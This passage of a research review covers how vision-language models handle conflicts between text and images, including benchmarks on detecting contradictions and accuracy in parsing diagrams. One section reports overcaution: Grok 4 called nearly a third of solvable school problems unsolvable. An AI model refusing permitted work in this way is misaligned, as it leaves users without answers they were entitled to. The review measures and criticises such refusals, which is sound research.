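Two newer closed models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, shifted in the same direction on charts. Neither gives access to the probabilities of supplied answers, so the study counted the answers they wrote, with reasoning turned off or at its minimum. With the chart lightly blurred, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the report in 3.5% of the answers that matched either source, and Gemini-3.5-Flash in 14.4%. Both followed the report much more often once the chart was moderately or heavily degraded. On 300 arithmetic pairs, GPT-5.6-Luna shifted as the open models did, by 61 points towards the image when the text was degraded and 32 points towards the text when the image was degraded. The study did not test Gemini-3.5-Flash on arithmetic.

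These two are the most recent closed models with published results on conflicts between charts and text, and their answers mostly followed the chart. Neither is among the leading models of late 2026.

### Whether an additive rule explains the reversal

*Which Source Wins?* concludes that reliance on a source depends on the task and the kind of evidence, but leaves the cause open. Barua and colleagues' rule suggests a fairly simple one. If heavy degradation removes all the evidence from a source, then degrading the text shifts the model's preference by the weighted text evidence, and degrading the image shifts it by the weighted image evidence. The difference between the two shifts is therefore the difference between the two contributions, which is also the model's preference on the clean pair, leaving aside the prior. So a model will react more to losing whichever source it follows when both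 are legible, even if it has no separate sensitivity to one kind of damage.

The written answers fit this well. On charts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B moved 95.7 points towards the report when the chart was degraded, but only 3.7 points towards the chart when the report was degraded. It must already have followed the chart in at least 95.7% of clean cases, so it had almost no room to move further that way. For every open model with enough usable answers, the two shifts add up to between 96 and 100 points, so the models switched almost completely to whichever source was still legible. InternVL2-8B was the one exception to the chart pattern. Its shifts of 29 points towards the report and 68 towards the chart imply that it had followed the report in roughly 70% of clean cases. GPT-5.6-Luna chose the text in 60% to 66% of clean arithmetic pairs, which matches the direction of its result.

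The reversal may therefore reflect which source the models followed before any input was degraded. That would still be a real difference between tasks, and the rule can represent it as a change in the evidence, the weights or both. Qwen3.5-4B's ratio of contributions rose from just under 1 on one dataset to nearly 2 on another, although its weights changed little.

However, nobody has tested this explanation. A test would need each model's preference from the text alone and from the image alone, and *Which Source Wins?* reports only accuracy for single sources. The rule also fits the arithmetic pairs poorly, because it assumes one question with two candidate answers. In those pairs, each source contains its own question, so there is no shared question to ask without the sources and no obvious prior.

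The wording of the prompt also matters. When the prompt presented the text as the problem and the image as an attachment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's result on GSM8K was +0.81 instead of +0.06. The evidence was the same, so under the rule the change would have to be a shift in the weights or the prior. Weights that depend on how a tester introduces the sources describe a model less well than stable weights.

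### Relative uncertainty

A year earlier, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had proposed a related account, based on uncertainty, in *When Modalities Conflict*. They drew coloured shapes and made the target shape's colour harder to see in 14 steps, by shrinking the target, covering parts of it and adding up to 70 other shapes. The accompanying text gave a false colour for the target at three levels of difficulty. It either stated the colour, compared the target with a second shape whose colour it gave, or compared it with something real, such as the wings of a morpho butterfly.

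They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and higher when it spreads the probability out. A model that gives red 90% and orange 10% has an entropy of 0.33, and one that gives each 50% has an entropy of 0.69. They computed this for the text alone, Ht, and for the image alone, Hv, and combined the two:

relative uncertainty = 2 × (Ht − Hv) / (Ht + Hv)

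The result ranges from −2, when all the uncertainty is in the image, to +2, when it is all in the text. With Ht = 0.3 and Hv = 0.9, the result is −1.

For all six LLaVA and Qwen models, the text preference ratio fell steadily as relative uncertainty rose. The models differed in the relative uncertainty at which the ratio crossed 50%, which Zhang and colleagues call the balance point and treat as a model's inherent preference. The Qwen models had balance points below zero, meaning that the text had to be clearly easier than the image for them to follow it half the time. The LLaVA models had balance points near or above zero.

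Qwen2.5-VL has a stronger inherent preference for images than Qwen2-VL, as shown by its balance point, which is farther from zero. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often, but that comparison is misleading because Qwen2-VL also found these images easier relative to the text.

The balance point serves much the same purpose as the ratio of weights in the cue combination rule, and it has the same limitation. It varies significantly between datasets in Zhang and colleagues' own further tests, although they call it stable. The formula also loses information, because it depends only on the ratio of the two entropies. Values of 0.01 and 0.03 give the same result as 0.5 and 1.5, although the model is almost certain in the first case and quite unsure in the second. The cue combination rule keeps that distinction. It also predicts individual preferences, whereas the balance-point account describes averages.

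Zhang and colleagues also looked for the conflict inside the models with the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to the vectors of an earlier layer. This shows the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. They counted how often the leading answer switched between the text's colour and the image's colour from one layer to the next. LLaVA-1.6-7B switched 1.43 times on average near its balance point and 0.71 times elsewhere. Switches were rare when the text gave the colour of a different shape and so didn't conflict with the image.

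They present these oscillations as the reason models waver between sources, but counting them doesn't establish that. Near the balance point, the two answers have nearly equal scores in many layers, so small changes will reverse their order whatever the model is doing. Showing that the oscillations affect the final answer would require changing something inside the model.

### Changing the components that favour one source

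In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired images with false captions, such as a photo of a dog with "A photo of a cat". They asked four models of about 7 billion parameters to report either what the image showed or what the caption said, so every question had a correct answer. The models often reported the source they weren't asked about. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision had particular trouble reporting the caption, which is the opposite of a bias toward text.

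Hua and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might fail to represent one of the sources, fail to represent the disagreement, or represent one source too weakly. To test the first two, they trained linear classifiers on the models' internal vectors. On Pascal VOC, a set of object photographs, the classifiers identified both the object in the image and the object in the caption with high accuracy. Another classifier, using vectors from the final layers, distinguished consistent pairs from inconsistent ones almost perfectly. The vectors therefore contain the information that a conflict exists, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

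To test the third explanation, they grouped the vectors by similarity and checked whether the groups matched the images or the captions. Qwen2.5-VL's vectors for Pascal VOC grouped by whichever source the question asked about. For CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images, they grouped by caption even when the question asked about the image, and the model got only 31.4% of those questions right. Across models and datasets, the grouping in the last layer had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because the last layer's vectors largely determine the next word, so vectors that lead to the same answer should be similar.

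The interventions are stronger evidence. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and pass different information between tokens. Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of one head at a time by factors from −10 to 10 in Qwen2.5-VL and recorded how its answers changed. Some heads raised the share of answers about the image regardless of the question, and others raised the share about the caption. A third kind, which they call router heads, strengthened whichever source the question asked about. The table shows accuracy in percent with one head of each kind amplified tenfold.

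| Head amplified | Image, Pascal VOC | Image, CIFAR-10 | Image, bird colours | Caption, Pascal VOC | Caption, CIFAR-10 | Caption, bird colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 34.5 | 59.4 | 86.0 | 98.3 | 78.1 |
| Router head | 95.2 | 44.5 | 60.8 | 92.3 | 98.1 | 73.2 |
| Image head | 96.3 | 47.5 | 63.1 | 55.0 | 90.5 | 43.5 |
| Caption head | 73.5 | 24.8 | 40.3 | 96.3 | 99.3 | 95.6 |

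The researchers found these heads using 200 Pascal VOC prompts, and the effects mostly carried over to the other datasets. The image and caption heads act like an increase in the image weight or the text weight in the cue combination rule, so these weights may correspond to actual components of the network. No one has checked whether the same heads account for the fitted weights.

A tenfold amplification is far outside a head's normal range, though, so it shows how the head can change an answer but is weak evidence of how much the head normally contributes. Even with the image head amplified, Qwen2.5-VL got fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 image questions right. Weak image evidence may be part of the problem, since CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and amplifying a head can't add detail that the image lacks.

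### Whether models perceive the image and overrule it

If a model gives the wrong colour for an object in plain view, it may have failed to perceive the colour, or it may have perceived it and based its answer on something else. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, argue for the second explanation, based on a study of ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their standard example is a picture of a blue banana that a model calls yellow. Here the image evidence conflicts with what the model learned in training, which is the prior in the cue combination rule, and not with any text.

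Their best evidence comes from linear classifiers, which recovered the altered colour from the vectors a tenth of the way through each of the seven smaller models. The classifiers were about as confident when the model went on to name the usual colour as when it named the one in the picture. The difference that the altered colour made to a model's vectors was also a poor predictor of whether the model would follow the image, scoring 0.528 on a scale where chance is 0.5.

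Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that the gap between the two answers' scores in the final layer predicts success, with a correlation of 0.847 across seven models. But they count a success when the image's answer has the higher score in that layer, so the correlation is between the average gap and how often the gap is positive, which we would expect to be related.

They looked for causes using activation patching. They ran a model on the blue banana and on an ordinary yellow one, then repeated the blue run with all the vectors in one layer replaced by those from the yellow run. The answer changed from blue to yellow in 60% to 84% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing only the vectors for the vision tokens had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing only those for the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers. Replacing only the last token's vector, the usual method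 for language models, changed at most 1%.

This shows where the colour information is at that layer and that the model still uses it afterwards. It doesn't show that prior knowledge overrules the image. Vectors from a yellow banana encode its colour, so a model that relied only on the image tokens would also switch to yellow. Separating the two explanations would require inserting vectors from a banana of a third colour, such as red.

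Finally, they tried to steer three of the smaller models towards the image. They averaged the difference between vectors for altered and ordinary pictures and added it to every token in one layer. This raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy on 293 altered pictures from 88.4% to 91.8%. A variant that adjusts selected features of the vectors raised InternVL2's accuracy from 83.6% to 87.4%, correcting 14 answers and spoiling 3. The gains are small, and each is the best result from several layers, so they may be partly luck. The added vector might also just push the model towards unusual colours, which a test on pictures of ordinary bananas would show.

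Steering worked best in early layers. In InternVL2, it added 3.4 points at layer 3 but at most 0.3 at layer 26, near where the image's answer typically overtakes the usual one. Steering therefore seems less effective around the layer where the outcome becomes visible.

For everyday objects, there is decent evidence that small and medium open models often represent what the image shows but give a different answer. The classifier that Abdullaeva and colleagues trained on CLIP's output suggests the same for simple geometric figures. However, the right-angle mark in the triangle problem is much smaller than a blue banana that fills much of the picture, so a model that follows the text could have lost the mark before any conflict arose. No published study appears to have examined a model's internals when a written condition contradicts a mark in a geometry diagram, and outside researchers can't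 run these interventions on closed models.

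## Whether models notice a contradiction and say so

If the answer key follows the diagram, a model that answers 3 to the contradictory triangle problem gets full marks, even if it never tells the student that the text puts the right angle in another corner. To report the contradiction, the model has to read the right angle at D in the diagram and the one at B in the text, recognise that a triangle can't have both, and say so. Reading the diagram is enough to answer 3. A model can also report the contradiction without giving an answer, because nothing in the problem shows whether the text or the diagram is wrong.

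Models can perceive an input correctly but miss a contradiction, or recognise a conflict but ignore it in their answers. In *CrossCheck-Bench* (2025), the scores of 13 models fell consistently as the questions moved from perception to detecting contradictions. In one example, a model correctly answers a question about what it sees, then fails the questions about a conflict that depend on that answer. Jia, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, found that models can recognise a conflict between the evidence they receive and what they learned in training, but still tend to answer from their training. Hua and colleagues trained classifiers on models' internal vectors, and these also detected conflicts that the models' answers often ignored.

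### Flawed premises in mathematics questions

*Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, August 2025) presents ISEval, a test of how often models report a flaw in a mathematics question. The questions and their images come from the MathVision and MathVista benchmarks. GPT-4o rewrote the text of each question to plant one of seven kinds of flaw, and annotators reviewed the results until there were 300 inputs of each kind. Each input has two versions, one of which adds an instruction to check the premises for errors. OpenAI's o3 judged whether each response identified the planted flaw, and people checked its judgments.

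The table shows the percentage of flaws that two of the ten models reported.

| Flaw in the text | Example or description | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, told to check | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear reference | "One group of balls is removed", when there are two | 3.33 | 55.33 | 23.67 | 66.00 |
| Faulty wording | "The car travels for 60 m and 2 hours" | 1.00 | 56.33 | 13.67 | 50.33 |
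| Misused term | A square with a radius of 10 cm | 4.33 | 64.00 | 21.00 | 61.67 |
| Irrelevant or incorrect condition | A statement the solution doesn't need | 0.00 | 39.00 | 14.33 | 69.00 |
| Missing condition | A fact needed for the answer is absent | 4.33 | 48.00 | 16.67 | 45.67 |
| Mutually exclusive conditions | Two values for the same quantity | 3.33 | 39.00 | 13.33 | 27.67 |
| Misguided logic | A wrong formula or reasoning step | 16.67 | 84.33 | 51.00 | 83.67 |
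| Average | | 4.71 | 55.14 | 21.95 | 57.72 |

Every model reported far more of the flaws when given the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4's average rose from 8.43% to 39.10% and Grok 3's from 15.14% to 58.14%. The six open models reported between 3.67% and 5.90% of the flaws without the instruction and between 19.33% and 48.62% with it. Yang and colleagues conclude that models can criticise their inputs but rarely do so unprompted.

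That seems right, but the instruction may have led GPT-4o to make comparisons that it would otherwise have skipped, so this doesn't mean that it noticed half the flaws and didn't report them. The misguided logic category also raises the unprompted averages a lot. Without it, GPT-4o's would be 2.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 17.1%.

Mutually exclusive conditions are the closest of the seven to the contradictions discussed here. When told to look, all four closed models had their lowest or joint lowest detection rate on these, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed nearly three quarters of them. This is surprising, since two values for one quantity should be easier to spot than a misused term. Perhaps some of these conflicts only appear after a calculation.

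### What ISEval counts as a conflict between text and image

Yang and colleagues class four of their seven flaws as cross-modal inconsistencies, meaning conflicts between text and image: faulty wording, misused terms, missing conditions and mutually exclusive conditions. This category is too broad to isolate contradictions between text and diagram, because a reader can question a square's "radius" or notice two incompatible values in the text without seeing the image.

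Missing conditions are the most doubtful of the four because they include facts that the text omits but the image supplies. Textbook problems often leave facts to the diagram, but if a model answered one correctly without objecting to the text, ISEval would count that as a missed flaw. It would also count a missed flaw if a model ignored an irrelevant sentence without mentioning it, so GPT-4o's 0% in that row isn't necessarily a failure.

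Some of ISEval's inputs contain a contradiction between text and diagram. In one, the question refers to "only four rings" while the image shows eight. But the published results don't separate such cases from the rest, so ISEval gives no detection rate for them. Its three measures also don't include how often the models' final answers were right.

The third measure is whether a response relies on the image or the text, as judged by a model. For the four flaws classed as cross-modal, Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the image in 63.4% of responses and on the text in 35.5%. GPT-4o also relied more often on the image (54.8%, against 44.0% for the text). Grok 3 relied more often on the text (56.2%, against 41.0% for the image), as did the small open model aya-vision-8b (69.6% against 26.7%). For the other three flaws, all ten models relied more on the text.

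Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger models turn to the image when the sources conflict, but the two groups contain different flaws, which could themselves produce the shift. If a needed fact is missing from the text, a model may have to take it from the image to answer the question. If the text contains a wrong formula, the response will naturally discuss the text. A fair comparison would use the same questions with and without a contradiction.

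### Contradictory captions

*CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) uses simpler material, in which the text and the image really do disagree. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed one object or attribute in each photograph's caption, such as turning an orange item blue, and a question asks about the changed detail. The test set contains 1,289 human-verified examples. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is always the statement that the information conflicts and the question can't be answered. The other options are the image's answer, the caption's answer, and an unrelated answer.

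The table shows how often a model chose each option, in percent. It leaves out the unrelated answer and responses that matched no option.

| Model | Reported the conflict | Image's answer | Caption's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 | 86.8 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.1 | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.6 | 69.6 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.1 | 77.0 | 14.2 |
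| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.8 | 81.5 | 12.8 |

A model can answer according to the image without reporting that the image and text conflict. Qwen3-VL-30B would score 81.5% under an answer key that follows the image, well ahead of GPT-5, but it reported fewer than one in 25 conflicts.

The answer format affected how often some models reported conflicts. When models wrote their own answers, GPT-4.1 mini reported 39.9% of the conflicts and Qwen3-VL-30B reported 19.8%. GPT-5's rate fell to 81.2%, mostly because it returned more empty responses.

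The evaluation prompts tell the model what to do if the image and the description contradict each other, although Popordanoska and colleagues describe the detection as spontaneous. The results are therefore comparable to ISEval's results with an instruction to check, and they don't show what GPT-5 would do without one. The task is also easier than finding a flaw in a mathematics problem, because the question asks directly about the detail that differs.

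A smaller set of 271 examples is closer to geometry because the captions reverse a spatial relation, such as left and right or above and below. GPT-5 reported 68.2% of these conflicts, compared with 86.8% in the main test. More than half of this drop came from responses that matched no option, which rose from 1.2% to 12.9%. GPT-5 chose the caption's answer in 17.2% of cases, up from 10.7%. Spatial conflicts seem harder for it to catch, but by less than the 18.6-point drop suggests.

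Popordanoska and colleagues also tested seven older open models on the original, consistent captions, where the model should simply answer the question. InstructBLIP, the best open model at reporting conflicts, caught 63.5% of them but answered only 42.7% of the consistent examples correctly. Its errors on the consistent examples may include many false reports of a conflict, but the published table doesn't give the number. InternVL 1.5 reported only 16.3% of conflicts and answered 92.5% of the consistent examples correctly. The study doesn't give results on consistent examples for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their false alarm rates on captions are unknown.

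A model can learn to report more conflicts without raising many false alarms. When Popordanoska and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on a mixture of contradictory and original captions, its detection rate in the open-ended version rose from 0% to 76.9%. It still answered 91.2% of the consistent examples correctly, down from 92.8%. However, its score on a general set of questions about images fell from 60.8% to 43.9%.

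### Mismatches in pages and slides

In a web page or a poster, a model may have to find the disputed detail among many others. *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)* (2025) plants five kinds of mismatch in web pages, office documents and posters:

- factual contradictions between two elements, which may both be text or both be images
- wrong names for people, places, brands or objects
- clashes of tone, theme or situation
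- numbers that disagree
- impossible dates or positions

A clash of tone is not a contradiction in the sense used here, but several of the other kinds can be.

According to Popordanoska and colleagues, the benchmark has 534 examples, and its prompt asks which elements are inconsistent. The prompt therefore reveals that something is wrong, and the model only has to locate it. Yang and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 did well on the benchmark while open models struggled. This result doesn't show how often o1 would have noticed a mismatch without that prompt. It can't measure false alarms either, because every question contains an inconsistency.

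### Declining to answer and inventing an answer

A model that doesn't report a conflict may still abstain, meaning that it declines to answer. *When Image and Text Disagree* (Catapang, 2026) introduces CMC-Bench, a benchmark built to distinguish abstaining from making up an answer. It covers systems that look up documents and give their text and images to a model as evidence. Its 3,768 examples come from chart questions and from MMMU, a set of exam-style questions with images. They contain four types of conflict, over facts, dates, entities and granularity (how specific a statement is).

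Each question can appear with support for the right answer in the image only, the text only, both, or neither. Four open models lost between 17 and 46 points of accuracy under conflict, and they failed in different ways. Qwen3-VL-4B abstained on 31.7% of the conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B gave unsupported answers on 51.9%. Catapang argues that a single hallucination score would hide this difference, which matters to users because an abstention, unlike an unsupported answer, prompts a second look.

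*CARGO-VL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three more models on a held-out part of the benchmark and used another model to classify their responses. The table shows the results, in percent, before any special training.

| Model | Correct when both sources agree | Abstained under conflict | Answer from neither source under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 32.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemma-26B | 95.2 | 31.0 | 10.2 |
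| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.8 | 26.5 | 12.0 |

The first column puts an upper limit on each model's false alarm rate. GPT-4o answered 94.7% of the questions correctly when the sources agreed, so it can't have abstained on more than 5.3% of them. The limits for the other two models are 4.8% and 6.2%. These are the most useful figures available on false alarms, although the models are not among the leading ones of late 2026.

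The abstention rate is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues use it to measure conflict detection and treat a higher rate as better. But by their definition of good behaviour, a model should answer whenever one source is right and abstain only when neither is. The test has equal numbers of cases in each of the three conflict conditions, so a perfect model would abstain on exactly a third of the cases. GPT-4o's rate of 32.0% could be nearly ideal, or it could consist largely of abstentions on cases the model should have answered. A model may also abstain because it can't read the chart, without noticing any conflict.

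The accuracy score for cases where neither source is right has a related problem. Jiang and colleagues explain that it officially counts both abstentions and answers matching neither source as correct. GPT-4o's 88.3% in this condition may therefore mix invented answers with abstentions, which Catapang set out to avoid.

The evidence in the benchmark may also be insufficient to determine the expected answer. In one example, a chart supports 2019 and the accompanying text gives 2020. The expected answer is 2019, but a model can't know that unless it has another reason to trust the chart. Reporting both dates would be more useful to a reader than choosing one, but it would not earn full credit under this answer key.

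### Missing figures

Omissions test the related ability to notice that a fact is missing. The six models in *Seeing Is Solving* attempted each of its 376 school problems three times with the essential figure and three times without it. The response format required them to state whether the problem was solvable, and a "no" counted as a refusal.

Without the figure, the models refused in 95.4% to 98.9% of attempts and answered correctly in only 0.9% to 2.7%. These refusal rates are much higher than the detection rates in ISEval, but a missing figure is far more obvious than a misplaced right-angle mark. The text may also mention the missing diagram, and the study didn't examine how much such wording helped. The required field also prompted the model to consider whether it could solve the problem. These results therefore don't show that a model would notice if someone erased only the square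 at D.

The attempts with the figure measure false alarms, since every problem was solvable. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Refused without figure (%) | Refused with figure (%) | Correct among attempts answered with figure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 98.9 | 31.7 | 59.4 |
| o3 | 97.6 | 19.1 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.7 | 15.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 13.3 | 43.5 |
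| o4-mini | 96.1 | 10.7 | 64.5 |
| Grok 2 Vision | 95.4 | 6.7 | 36.9 |

Grok 4 called the problem unsolvable in almost a third of its attempts at solvable problems. Refusing can be sensible when a model can't make out the figure, and it is better than giving a confident wrong answer. But Grok 4's remaining answers weren't unusually accurate, as they should have been if it had refused mainly on problems it would have got wrong. It refused three times as often as o4-mini but was right less often when it did answer.

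The two rates also don't rise and fall together across models. Grok 2 Vision refused least with the figure, but its refusal rate without the figure was only 3.5 points below Grok 4's. Although it raised few false alarms, it judged its own answers poorly, since nearly two thirds of them were wrong.

### The cost of telling a model to check

ISEval suggests that models point out many more flaws when given a one-sentence instruction to check for errors. But every ISEval input contains a flaw, so the study can't show how often the same instruction leads a model to object to a sound problem. A model must identify the planted flaw to pass, so general complaints aren't enough, although the scoring doesn't penalize additional, mistaken complaints.

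False alarms matter because most problems that people give to a model are probably sound. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 problems contain a contradiction, and that a model told to check catches 39% of them, as GPT-4o did with mutually exclusive conditions. It would report about 8 real contradictions. If it also objected to 10% of the sound problems, it would raise 98 false alarms, and only about one report in 13 would be right. With a false alarm rate of 1%, nearly half of the reports would be right. The detection rate is the same in both cases, so users can't judge whether the check is worth having from a study that reports only detection.

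False alarms are a particular risk in geometry, because a model told to look for errors may object to a drawing that is merely not to scale. A fair test would include sound problems whose diagrams have misleading proportions, and sound problems that give some facts only in the diagram. It would also present every problem with and without the instruction to look for errors, to separate the false alarms that the instruction causes from those that the model raises anyway. No published study appears to have done this for text and diagrams, with either the leading models of late 2026 or older ones.

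The harm from a false alarm depends partly on what the model does after finding a possible error. A refusal withholds an answer that may have been right. If the model answers and names the two statements that seem to conflict, a person can glance at the page and dismiss a false alarm. An automated process would need its own way to check the statements, such as a symbolic solver.

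## Extracting relations from a diagram

A program can compare a text with a diagram only if both are in the same form. This is usually achieved by diagram parsing, which extracts visual relations from the image and expresses them as formal statements. In *A Survey of Deep Learning for Geometry Problem Solving*, Ma, Wang and Jin (2025) distinguish parsing from two earlier tasks, recognising the elements of a figure and recognising how they are arranged. Errors in either task carry over into the formal statements.

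### From pixels to statements

A geometry parser usually starts by finding the points, lines and circles in a diagram. *Inter-GPS* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) does this with the Hough transform, which counts the dark pixels on each possible line or circle and keeps those with the highest counts. A neural network then locates the symbols and labels, and a text-recognition tool reads the labels. *From Symbolic Perception to Logical Deduction* (Dai, Cabral and colleagues, 2026) follows much the same plan with newer components. It uses a trained detector for line segments, merges overlapping detections, and keeps the Hough transform for circles. It then derives points and angles from where the lines and circles meet.

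Next, the parser attaches each symbol and label to a part of the figure. In the triangle problem, the program can't use the label 4 until it is matched to the length of BD. Some earlier programs attached each symbol to the nearest part. Lu and colleagues instead choose the attachments with the smallest total distance between symbols and parts, and allow only those that make sense, such as attaching a right-angle square only to two lines that are perpendicular in the drawing.

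That rule, applied strictly, conflicts with the convention that a figure need not be drawn to scale. If someone draws the angle at D as 80° and marks it with a square, a human reader takes it for a right angle, but the parser would have to drop the square or attach it elsewhere. Distance can also be misleading, because if D lies on side BC, a label 4 beside BD could be the length of BD or of the whole side.

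Finally, the parser writes the relations in a formal language. The one that Lu and colleagues designed has 91 predicates, such as Line, LengthOf and Perpendicular, and a statement applies them to particular parts. These are the relations of the triangle problem:

| Read from the diagram | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| Label 5 attached to AB | Equals(LengthOf(Line(A,B)), 5) |
| Label 4 attached to BD | Equals(LengthOf(Line(B,D)), 4) |
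| Square at D attached to AD and BD | Perpendicular(Line(A,D), Line(B,D)) |

The question "Find AD" becomes Find(LengthOf(Line(A,D))). A symbolic solver, which applies theorems as explicit rules, can use Pythagoras' theorem on these statements to get AD = 3. If the text puts the right angle at B, it adds Perpendicular(Line(A,B), Line(B,D)). Because the two contradictory statements are now in the same notation, a program can find the contradiction, but it still needs a rule for which statement to keep.

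The choice of predicates also determines what a parser ignores. This language has no predicate for "longer than", so if the drawing shows AD slightly longer than BD, the misleading proportion never reaches the solver. But a language can also omit information the solver needs. Dai and colleagues note that PointLiesOnLine only encodes collinearity, so they also record the order of points along each line. For example, if BD = 4 and DC = 2, then BC is 6 if D lies between B and C, but 2 if C lies between B and D.

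Flow charts, circuits and food webs are usually represented as graphs, which consist of labelled nodes and the edges between them. An arrow from node A to node B becomes the ordered pair (A, B), sometimes with the label printed on the arrow.

### Inter-GPS and PGDPNet

Lu and colleagues tested their system on Geometry3K, a set of 3,002 textbook problems with four answer options each. Annotators wrote the correct statements for every problem, on average about nine from the diagram and two from the text. Without the diagram's statements, the solver scored 25.4%, about the same as guessing. With statements from the automatic parsers, it scored 57.5%. Replacing only the diagram's statements with the annotators' raised the score to 75.0%, and replacing the text's as well raised it to 78.3%. Reading the diagram was therefore by far the weaker of the two parsing steps.

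These scores understate the difference because the system guessed an answer whenever it found no solution. If every solution it found was correct, it solved about 43% of the problems from the parsed statements and 71% from the annotated ones.

A year later, *Plane Geometry Diagram Parsing* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2022) introduced PGDPNet, a single trained network that replaced the hand-written rules. It assigns individual pixels to lines and circles instead of drawing boxes around them, because a box around a slanted line also covers much of the rest of the figure. A graph neural network, which passes information between candidate parts, then predicts which labels and symbols belong to which parts.

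The standard measure of extraction is F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted relations that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct relations that the parser extracted). If a diagram has three relations and a parser returns four, of which two are right, its precision is 50%, its recall 67% and its F1 57%. PGDPNet had an F1 above 99% for points, lines and circles and 98.1% for the relations between parts, but it got the complete set of statements right for only 84.7% of the 1,000 test diagrams. Small error rates add up when a diagram has several relations. For example, a parser that reads each of nine relations correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, gets all nine right only 83% of the time.

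The Inter-GPS parser got 27.3% of the same diagrams completely right. When Zhang and colleagues gave PGDPNet's output to the Inter-GPS solver, accuracy on Geometry3K rose to 74.1%, close to the 75.9% the solver reached with their own corrected annotations.

Some of the remaining errors came from labels whose meaning is unclear from the drawing alone. In one figure, PGDPNet interpreted the number 8 as a circle's radius, but the problem's text shows that it names an angle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a parser should also use the text. That would help with ambiguous labels, but the parser's output would no longer be an independent check on the text.

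### Current accuracy on geometry diagrams

In April 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geoparsing*, retested both systems, along with general vision-language models, on a more varied set of plane figures, some handwritten. The table gives F1 in percent. "Marked relations" covers lengths, angle sizes, parallels and perpendiculars. The last column is the share of diagrams with no errors.

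| Parser | Points | Lines | Circles | Marked relations | Entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-GPS | 62.2 | 6.7 | 1.8 | 11.6 | not reported |
| PGDPNet | 91.4 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 57.1 | not reported |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.3 | 62.4 | 84.6 | 60.1 | 30.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 94.3 | 73.0 | 88.5 | 69.1 | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 85.3 | 91.5 | 76.1 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.9 | 97.5 | 96.2 | 82.7 | 63.9 |
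| GDP-4B-RL | 99.6 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 90.7 | 72.8 |

GDP-4B-RL is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model that Wang and colleagues trained on 26,000 similar diagrams. Every general model did worst or nearly worst on marked relations, such as the right angle in the triangle problem. Gemini 3 Flash read almost all the points, lines and circles correctly but made at least one error in more than a third of the diagrams.

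PGDPNet's large drop from its 2022 scores suggests that a parser trained on one style of textbook figure performs poorly on others. But the two studies also score lines differently. Inter-GPS returned about 28 lines for every correct one, which may partly reflect a different way of listing segments rather than poor detection.

Wang and colleagues removed blurry and low-resolution images before testing, so the scores don't measure how well extraction withstands noise. The scores also predate the leading models of late 2026, for which there seem to be no comparable geometry results.

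### Nodes are easy, edges are hard

More recent results cover diagrams made of nodes and links. In *Knossos and Ariadne*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated 19,200 diagrams, including food webs, workflows, circuits and route maps, so the exact source structure of each is known. They tested models on 1,200 of these and on 162 real diagrams from TopoBench-180, a human-checked set introduced in *TopoAgent* (2026). An edge counts as correct if it joins the right two nodes in the right direction. All figures are F1 scores in percent.

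| Model | Nodes, generated | Edges, generated | Edges, real web-style | Edges, real network-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.2 | 46.1 | 44.1 | 49.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.4 | 70.4 | 81.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 96.8 | 81.1 | 80.3 | 68.7 |
| Ariadne (trained Qwen3-VL-8B) | 97.8 | 91.6 | 68.6 | 53.2 |

All four models found nearly all the nodes in the generated diagrams. The small open model scored within three points of the best model on nodes but barely half the best score on edges. Ariadne lists the nodes first, then finds the edges leaving a few nodes at a time. It beat GPT-5.6 on the kind of diagram it was trained on but lost on real ones, partly because it missed more nodes there. When Ariadne was given the correct nodes, its average edge score on the real diagrams rose from 60.9% to 78.2%.

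GPT-5.6's edge score fell from 94.4% on simple diagrams to 76.8% on difficult ones, which have more nodes, links and crossings. Arrow direction made almost no difference. Claude Opus 5's results varied widely, from 96.5% on natural processes to 51.1% on networks. Notation could explain some of this variation, because the benchmark represents a link without an arrowhead as two edges, one in each direction. A model that lists such a link once matches only one of the two edges.

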